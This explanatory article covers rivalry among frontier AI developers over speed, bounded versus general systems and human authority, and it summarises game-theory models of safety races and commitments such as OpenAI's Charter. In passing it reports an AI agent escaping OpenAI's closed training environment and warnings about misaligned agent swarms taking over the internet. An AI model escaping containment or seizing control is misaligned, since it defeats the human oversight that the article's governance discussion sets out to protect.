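# Competition between AI developers racing to general superintelligence and developers that put human control first

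## The two strategies and the companies that hold them

A small group of companies, known as frontier developers, trains the most capable AI models. Most say they are working towards systems that will equal or surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. Several also say they would accept limits on what those systems can do, how independently they act or how soon they arrive, to keep people in charge. But the companies compete for customers, researchers and investors, so a limit that one accepts gives the others a chance to get ahead. Researchers began to model this rivalry in the 2010s, and by late 2026 the chief executives were arguing about it in public.

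### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and *superintelligence* means AI that goes far beyond human performance. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, the part of Microsoft that builds the company's own models, makes roughly the same distinction in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). Other writers use the terms more loosely. Axios' news report from the same week, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, uses both for AI that can equal or surpass human intelligence. A company can therefore say it is pursuing either one without committing to a test that its rivals would accept.

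An *open-ended system* is general, acts on its own and keeps improving without a fixed limit. Suleyman attributes its power to "learning to learn". Such a system would keep changing after its makers had checked it, so they would have to keep containing it and aligning it with human interests for as long as it ran. A *bounded system* has deliberate limits on its subject area, its autonomy or its self-improvement, so that people can direct and stop it. Suleyman's example is MAI-DxO, a system limited to medical diagnosis. By 2025 it had solved 85% of the case puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, against about 20% for the best doctors.

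A developer's *lead* is how far ahead it is of the next developer, usually counted in months. The *safety tax* is the capability, time or revenue that a developer gives up to make its system safer. OpenAI incurred this tax in September 2026, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The company's leaders said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

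A developer's lead limits how much time it can spend on safety without falling behind. A company six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra testing before a rival passes it, while a company level with its rival has no time to spare. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, applies the same reasoning to countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Beyond that point, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

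### Three separate choices

Calling laboratories "careful" or "reckless" tends to merge three decisions: what kind of system to build, how fast to build it, and whether people or AI should hold final authority once AI is the better judge. A company's choice on one doesn't determine its choice on the others. A self-driving car is about as bounded as an AI system can be, yet it makes driving decisions in place of a person. An open-ended system could in principle be limited to giving advice indefinitely. A company can build either kind quickly or slowly.

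OpenAI has argued most plainly for general systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set the goal in *Our principles* of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) added two more goals in *Built for broad benefit*, an automated AI researcher and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Suleyman instead wants Microsoft AI to build a "humanist superintelligence", consisting of systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on their autonomy. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, aims only to build safe superintelligence. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) describes it in *Ilya新模型要来了？* as a company with one goal, one product and one roadmap, which develops capability and safety together.

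OpenAI has since changed its position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Such limits are in principle a step towards a bounded system, though they would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

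The leaders of four companies came out for slower development within nine hours on September 12, 2026. Amodei went first with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, replied "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman also agreed, as did Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, who added that the details needed working through. These commitments are thin, since three of the four are short social media posts and the essay proposes less than a halt. Under its definition of pacing, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

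The dispute over final authority is the newest of the three, and its forecasts are easy to confuse with wishes. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, collected the leaders' statements. Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman wants people to have "agency over the future". Musk predicts that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", and he has also backed technology to strengthen the human brain so that people keep some advantage. Amodei has said that society will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Mills also reports, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees favour a wider transfer of authority. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that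 Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

The table shows these positions as of late 2026. A dash means that a company's leaders leave the question open in the statements above.

| Company | What kind of system | How fast | Who holds final authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General AI for everyone; since November 2026, shared limits on superintelligence | Slower, under rules that bind rivals too | People |
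| Anthropic | Powerful AI across medicine, science and other fields | Slower, without a pause | AI in some life-critical cases, people in many others |
| Google DeepMind | Ambitions similar to Microsoft's, according to Axios | Slower, details open | — |
| Meta | Ambitions similar to Microsoft's, according to Axios | — | People |
| SpaceXAI | — | Slower | Musk predicts that AI will dominate |
| Microsoft AI | Bounded systems for particular fields | As fast as possible, within constraints | People |
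| Safe Superintelligence | One safe superintelligence | No race to release products | — |

### Where the answers do not line up

The companies do not divide into two camps, because a company's answer in one column does not predict its answers in the others. The mismatch is greater when their conduct is considered.

Amodei of Anthropic warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Yet Mills describes Anthropic as the company in the lead. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning it, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's defence is that a careful company can lead its rivals to act more responsibly. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of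 some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that this method works best for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". His evidence that the good influence outweighs the acceleration is his own experience of hiring, and he is not a neutral witness.

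OpenAI's case is different because the same project, automating AI research, could serve either strategy. In June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They also wanted an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. By September the company was reporting that its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. That same week Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and Kahn reports that he hopes for a slowdown. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) is itself a hard research problem, and that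 researchers will need AI's help to solve it. An automated researcher is a safety measure if they are right and the most direct way to speed up the race if they are wrong, and an outsider could not tell which from the spending alone.

Microsoft AI has the clearest commitment to bounded systems, but it also wants to move quickly. "We are accelerationists," Suleyman told Axios in November 2025, adding that progress "can't be subject to no constraints". He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and, in the same interview, said he expected his team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. He also said that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, because performance gains will come from it. Self-improvement is one of the features that make a system open-ended, so Microsoft limits its systems' subject area and autonomy more firmly than their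 growth.

Microsoft AI's product list is broader than the talk of separate fields suggests. The website that carries its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model for "complex problems", without limiting it to a field. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code is a 37-page draft from September 2026, meant to guide model development from 2027 and ensure that people keep meaningful control over superintelligence. Suleyman also told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for the top laboratories to work together on safety, including by disclosing to third parties how capable their models are.

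Safe Superintelligence shows that a laboratory can stay out of the race for customers and still compete on capability. It calls its approach "scale in peace", and it has not chased frequent product updates or places on the model rankings. But in July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in it, and Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that by late August the company was close to showing a first product.

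### Two companies, each afraid to be careful alone

Nearly all of these leaders have spoken in favor of caution in some form, and nearly all are also pressing ahead. Hypocrisy is one explanation, but leaders acting in good faith could do the same because of what Suleyman calls a "collective action problem," in which less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than safer ones.

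Two hypothetical companies, A and B, are equally capable, and each must decide whether to work carefully over the coming year, with long tests and real limits, or to rush. The table gives invented scores for A in each outcome, and B's scores mirror A's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **A rushes** | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best when both are careful. A company that rushes alone wins customers but raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt it too, so that outcome gets a 3. Being careful alone is worst for A, because it loses its market and still faces the danger from B's system.

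If A is sure what B will do, A should do the same. Being careful gets A 4 rather than 3 if B is careful, and rushing gets A 2 rather than 0 if B rushes. If A is unsure and puts the probability that B will be careful at *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* to A on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Being careful is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds, so a company that is 60% confident its rival will be careful will still rush. B reasons the same way about A, so both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 by both being careful.

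Small changes in the scores greatly alter the result. If A has a lead, being careful alone harms it less and scores 1 instead of 0, so the confidence it needs that B will be careful falls from two-thirds to one-half. If the prize for winning is so large that rushing alone scores 5, A does better by rushing whatever B does, even if it trusts B to be careful.

Game theorists call the original version a stag hunt and the version with the larger prize a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, good evidence that a rival is being careful can be enough to persuade a company to be careful too. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, would supply such evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence does not remove the incentive to rush, so the companies will hold back only if a rule binds all of them and penalizes rushing. Altman and Brockman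 ask for shared rules because, they argue, cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind.

The central question about the real companies is which of these situations they are in, and whether one company's caution makes its rivals more careful or merely lets them overtake it. In the small table, A and B want the same prize, but a company that took bounded systems seriously might build a different product, for different customers, under different rules. It could then be careful even if its rivals were not, provided that buyers and investors did not leave it for a company building more general systems.

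## 2013 to 2021: the first models of a race that erodes safety

In October 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They wanted to know how careful the winning team would be. A team in their model can choose any level of safety between the two extremes, unlike companies A and B.

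### How a lead turns into safety

The race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

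A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety is its lead divided by the enmity:

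*s* = Δ / *e*

Here Δ is the top team's lead in capability over the runner-up. If that lead is larger than the enmity, *s* stays at 1.

The formula comes from the runner-up's incentive to overtake the leader. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore does not try to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses the highest safety level within that limit.

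Suppose A has a capability of 1.2, B has 1.0 and enmity is 0.5. A's lead is 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If A chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, B could overtake it with a level just under 0.4. B would then get almost 0.4, more than the 0.3 it would get by losing, so A would lose the race. Both would gain if A were completely safe and B let it win, since A would get 1 instead of 0.4 and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But A has no reason to trust B to do so, because B could beat a completely safe A with a safety level of almost 0.8.

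When enmity is at its maximum of 1, the formula matches the rule of thumb that a company can spend only its lead on safety. At an enmity of 0.5, the company can spend twice its lead, because its rival would rather lose to a fairly safe system than win with a much more dangerous one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

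### More teams and more information

The table shows the average chance of disaster under the model's formulas when the maximum capability is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they shrink the lead. The average capability gap between first and second is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting for winning. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

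In the model, teams that can see a rival just behind them cut safety to stay in front. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability cannot tell that the race is close, so they have less reason to gamble. This suggests that secrecy can reduce the risk. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, if enmity is low and corner-cutting counts for more than skill. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

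The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead made a team's probability of winning rise with its lead in score. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how steeply it rises. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 98% of the time when it is 20. They found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. This model seems the better guide for AI companies, whose research involves a good deal of luck.

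Both models examine what happens when developers know how capable their rivals are. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company would also report on its precautions, and neither model's result is a reason to oppose reporting on those.

### A race with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single choice with a repeated game in which each company plays SAFE or UNSAFE every round. A SAFE company pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an UNSAFE company pays nothing and moves faster. The companies split each round's market income in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. An UNSAFE company may also lose everything it has earned in a disaster, which is more likely the more often it has played UNSAFE. In some versions, an inspector may also catch an UNSAFE company, which then earns nothing for that round.

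Han and colleagues assume that companies tend to copy whichever rivals are doing well, rather than calculate their best move, and ask which behaviour takes over. Some companies always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others are conditional, starting with SAFE and then repeating their rival's last move.

In one of the main examples, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds at normal speed, and UNSAFE companies move 1.5 times as fast. At normal speed the prize is worth 100 a round, so the market income of 4 a round hardly matters. The table leaves that income out and shows a company's approximate earnings per round if always playing UNSAFE carries a 60% risk of disaster.

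| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Company plays SAFE** | 50 | 0 |
| **Company plays UNSAFE** | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies end up playing UNSAFE and earning 30 instead of 50.

The outcome depends on the risk of disaster. At this speed, SAFE play spreads on its own only when the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the companies would earn more if they all played SAFE, but UNSAFE play takes over, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they earn more if they all play UNSAFE, so a rule that forces them to play SAFE lowers their earnings. For any UNSAFE speed *v*, the lower threshold is 1 − 1/*v* and the upper is 1 − 1/(3*v*).

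The upper threshold is nearly 80%: an UNSAFE company's own chance of ruin must be that high before caution spreads, even though being UNSAFE makes it only 50% faster. With five companies in the race, the threshold rises to 94%, because a single UNSAFE company is enough to beat the rest. Conditional players do not help in a short race, because an UNSAFE rival gets half a step ahead in the first round and copying its moves from then on never closes the gap.

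If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so market income decides the outcome. Retaliation now works, and without inspections conditional play spreads once the risk of disaster exceeds 25%, whereas always playing SAFE spreads only above 64%. But the companies would earn more by taking the risk as long as it is below 50%. Between 25% and 50%, their caution therefore lowers their earnings, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging them to take risks.

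That advice depends on measuring welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race, which leaves out the harm a disaster does to customers or bystanders. If outsiders bear part of the harm, society has reason to want caution at lower levels of risk than the companies do.

### Penalties, rewards and pledges

A regulator who followed this model would need to know the risk of disaster and how much speed developers gain by cutting corners, but nobody knows either early in a technology's development. Two follow-up papers looked for measures that depend less on accurate estimates of both.

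In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race in which SAFE companies can give up some speed to slow an UNSAFE rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Severe penalties can make SAFE play win throughout the range where regulation helps, but they also suppress useful risk-taking when the danger is low. SAFE companies can instead speed one another up by sharing knowledge or staff. In several of the cases studied, these rewards increased SAFE play without suppressing useful risk-taking.

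*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two companies can agree beforehand to play SAFE. Only a company that signs and then breaks the agreement faces a penalty, either from the other signatory or from an outside institution. A company that refuses to sign can take risks without penalty, but most of the cautious strategies in the model then play UNSAFE against it to avoid falling behind. In short races, these agreements produced more SAFE play than penalties alone where caution was worthwhile, without preventing risk-taking where that was more useful. The result assumes that someone can detect and punish broken agreements.

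### Companies with unequal connections

In the basic game, every company is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the companies on networks, where each competes with its neighbours and copies them. When each company had four or eight neighbours on a regular grid, the results barely changed. On networks where a few companies have many links and most have few, UNSAFE play fell sharply in short races, although some need for regulation remained.

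A well-connected company competes in many races at once and adds up its earnings from all of them, so its neighbours tend to copy it. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore fixed some of the best-connected companies to SAFE permanently. In short races, a small minority of them could pull many of the others towards caution. In long races, fixing only the best-connected company out of 1,000 was usually enough to make the whole population SAFE, even where more risk-taking would have paid everyone better.

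But when the researchers divided each company's earnings by its number of links, the advantage of unequal networks almost vanished. The effect therefore depends on large companies being richer as well as better connected. The simulations also used 100 to 1,024 companies, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. Most of these developers compete directly with one another, which is closer to the basic game than to a network with a few hubs.

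### What would make companies cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call responsible development a collective action problem, as Suleyman did six years later. All three worked at OpenAI, which was a competitor in the race they described.

They ask why drug companies, which also gain from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that liability, regulation and customers make selling unsafe products expensive. Those pressures are weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the product, and companies can move away from strict regulators.

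Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which A needed to be more than two-thirds sure that B would be careful.

| Factor | Change in the example | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A thinks B is likelier to be careful | Openness about plans and practices |
| Shared upside | Both careful: 4 becomes 5 | Customers pay more for safe products |
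| Low exposure | Careful alone: 0 becomes 1 | Customers stay with a careful company |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone: 3 becomes 2 | Fines or liability for cutting corners |
| Shared downside | Both rush: 2 becomes 1 | Fines or liability for both companies |

Any one of the four changes in score lowers the confidence that A needs from two-thirds to one-half. The factors also reinforce one another. If B knows that A has more reason to be careful, B can trust A more, which gives B more reason to be careful too. Distrust can spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, working together on shared research problems, opening development to oversight and rewarding companies that meet higher standards.

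The paper has no data on how AI companies respond to such measures, so its best evidence comes from other industries. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. If so, cooperation between AI companies will probably need outside enforcement too.

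### The windfall clause

Another way to change the payoffs is to make winning less valuable. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), written by researchers mostly at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any windfall, meaning profits so large that a company could not earn them without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The proposal was meant to support people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, keep society stable and strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone, rather than to slow the race.

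The proposed rates work like income tax brackets, but they depend on a company's profits as a share of world output. The company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the proposal's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion.

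When a company makes the promise, the expected cost is much lower than the eventual payment would be. If the company has a 1% chance of ever earning such profits, and discounts future costs at 10% a year, the expected cost in 2019 is about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing windfalls might be better overall, but reply that a voluntary clause needs only the companies' consent and can send money across borders. They also concede that a company might use accounting tricks to avoid paying, or break its promise.

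*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a pledge by companies to give away part of the prize if they win. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity. How much the gap narrows depends on the share pledged and on how companies feel about the causes that receive the money.

In the case with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, A chose a safety level of 0.4. Suppose both companies pledge half the prize and consider giving the prize away only 20% as bad as a disaster. The formula then gives A a safety level of 0.72. A's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, even though it gives away half of what it wins, because it is much more likely to avoid a disaster.

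The original rates are too low to do this. The $488 billion in the example is just under 10% of the company's profits, and a pledge of that size would raise A's safety only from 0.40 to about 0.43. Bova and colleagues' design also takes effect only if every competitor signs, and their calculation assumes that the winner can share the prize as if it were money. If the prize is power over rivals, the winner cannot easily give half of it away and might be strong enough to ignore a court order to pay.

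### Do the assumptions fit companies with products to sell?

Of the assumptions in Armstrong's model, the single winner fits AI companies least well. They sell new products all the time, and several can earn money at once. Askell and colleagues point out that AI may be a perpetual race to stay in front. They add that latecomers in other industries often do well by learning from the leader's work. If that is true of AI, speed is worth less and the pressure to cut back on safety is weaker than in the model.

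Han's game fits better, because it includes both regular income and a final prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 months of ordinary sales. It outweighs those sales if the finish is much less than 100 months away, and matters little if the finish is much further off. Two companies with similar products could therefore behave differently because they disagree about when the race will end. One that expects superintelligence within a few years is in the short race, where UNSAFE play usually takes over, even if it has paying customers every month. One that expects to sell medical tools for decades is in the long race, where caution survives more easily. A developer of bounded systems therefore has more room to be careful, provided that it does not come to believe in the prize too.

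A one-off choice also poorly describes a company that releases many models. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, since a company can build trust early and respond if a rival cuts corners. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could leave no time to respond, which would make the race more like a single round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies how people behave over repeated rounds, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies how language models do.

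In the models of Armstrong and of Han, safety work takes time or money and does not increase sales. This assumption is partly right. OpenAI's leaders said that its pause in September 2026 hurt it competitively. But Askell and colleagues note that safer products can bring in more revenue and prevent lawsuits and reputational damage. For a company with customers, some safety work therefore pays for itself. The models apply best to safety work that does not, especially precautions that customers cannot see against rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

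The models also differ in who suffers from a disaster. In Armstrong's model everyone loses equally, whereas in Han's main version only the UNSAFE company loses. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which rivals share the loss. This did not change the thresholds in a short race, because a SAFE company that loses the prize has little left to lose. In a long race it made UNSAFE play more common, because a company could no longer protect itself by being careful. When rivals share the loss fully and there are no inspections, the risk at which conditional play spreads rises from 25% to 50%.

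AI companies face both private and shared losses. A faulty product mainly loses its maker customers, so each company has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. A runaway system could hurt them all, and one company's caution offers little protection if a rival builds it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later economic model, assumes this shared danger and allows for a delay before rivals can see what a company has built internally. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a race is more dangerous when the loser can also cause a disaster. This can happen once several companies have powerful systems in use, so even a careful leader with a long lead cannot make the race safe by itself.

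## 2015 to 2024: companies founded to be the careful one

Armstrong's model takes the number of teams as given. In the actual race, several teams exist because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead.

### Why the founders left

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to messages from Musk's later lawsuit collected by Tech Emails. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", but both men worried at least as much about who would own powerful AI. In response, they helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit that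 would spread the technology widely.

According to OpenAI (2024), when the founders discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017, Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but did not want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk left the board in February 2018 and started xAI in March 2023. OpenAI published this account while fighting his lawsuit, so its commentary is partisan, but the account reproduces emails from the time.

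Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. He said they had not left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, although people often assumed they had. Anthropic set out its own vision in the 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and feared that competition would push companies or countries to deploy systems they could not trust. It also argued that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, so a safety laboratory would have to build them.

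Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple (Hetzner, 2024). In its founding statement, the company promises to insulate its work from "short-term commercial pressures". The statement names no rival, but both OpenAI and Anthropic faced such pressures by then.

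Each group also concluded that it had to compete at the frontier. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to do to build safe AGI: have the best results every year, grow from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion in total. A nonprofit could not easily raise that much, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a capped return.

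### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate ...". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

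In the example from Armstrong's model, company A could not trust company B to hold back and let A win safely. The Charter is a public promise by B to do so. Its weakness is that B also decides whether A qualifies.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions, largely because of how they are worded. The rival must be closer to AGI than OpenAI is, and OpenAI was ahead or nearly level for most of the following years. OpenAI must also judge the rival's values to be sound, and the most obvious candidate, Anthropic, was founded by people who had left OpenAI. The two-year test also depends on a forecast. Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. That would have met the time limit only if OpenAI had believed the forecast and thought Anthropic would get there first. By then, standing aside would also have meant abandoning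 a business into which investors had put billions of dollars.

The two companies came closest to merging in November 2023. Reuters reported that OpenAI's directors, who had just dismissed Altman, approached Amodei about replacing him and combining the companies. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. The directors were trying to resolve a leadership crisis, and there is no sign that they thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

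In February 2023, OpenAI still cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, listing it with the cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to keep its incentives sound. OpenAI has since removed the cap. It also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The principles Altman published in April 2026 leave the clause out. He expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, a much smaller concession than giving up the race.

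OpenAI's new principles omit the Charter's promise to step aside, and in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) concludes from this that OpenAI will no longer do so. That forecast may be right, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and no outside body had the power to ask which document counted.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have a different answer to the charge that they joined a race they consider dangerous. They argue for a "race to the top", in which a careful company can raise standards across the industry, provided it is near the front. It can show that a business can take a precaution and still succeed, which makes it harder for rivals to refuse to do the same. It can also put pressure on rivals through hiring, as in Amodei's account of recruits who turned other companies down. And lawmakers find it easier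 to require something that a successful company already does.

Amodei's example in the Fridman interview was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He said that Anthropic had worked on it for years without commercial benefit and that other companies then took it up. The example is weaker than it sounds because Chris Olah, who led the work, had already done similar research at Google and OpenAI.

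Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and said it hoped rivals would adopt similar policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. OpenAI said it would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and stop developing any still rated critical.

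Google DeepMind published its own framework on May 17, 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds they had set.

The number of companies grew from one to 16 in eight months, and the later frameworks resemble the first, which fits Amodei's argument. But the nonprofit now called METR, which tests models and does not build them, developed much of the underlying idea. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the British and South Korean governments brokered the Seoul promises. Anthropic probably made the governments' request easier by showing that a commercial laboratory could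 operate under such a policy, but it seems unlikely that all 16 companies would have signed without the governments.

The companies were also more willing to copy the framework than to accept the limits it placed on them. Each chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. By the end of 2024, none had announced halting a model's training because of its framework. From 2025, some rewrote their frameworks to take account of what rivals were doing.

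The evidence on law and recruitment is also mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and follow them. Anthropic secured amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic did attract safety researchers, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. But a company that recruits its rivals' most cautious staff leaves those rivals with fewer people to argue for caution. It can also lose such people itself, as Anthropic did when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026.

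### The cost of one more competitor

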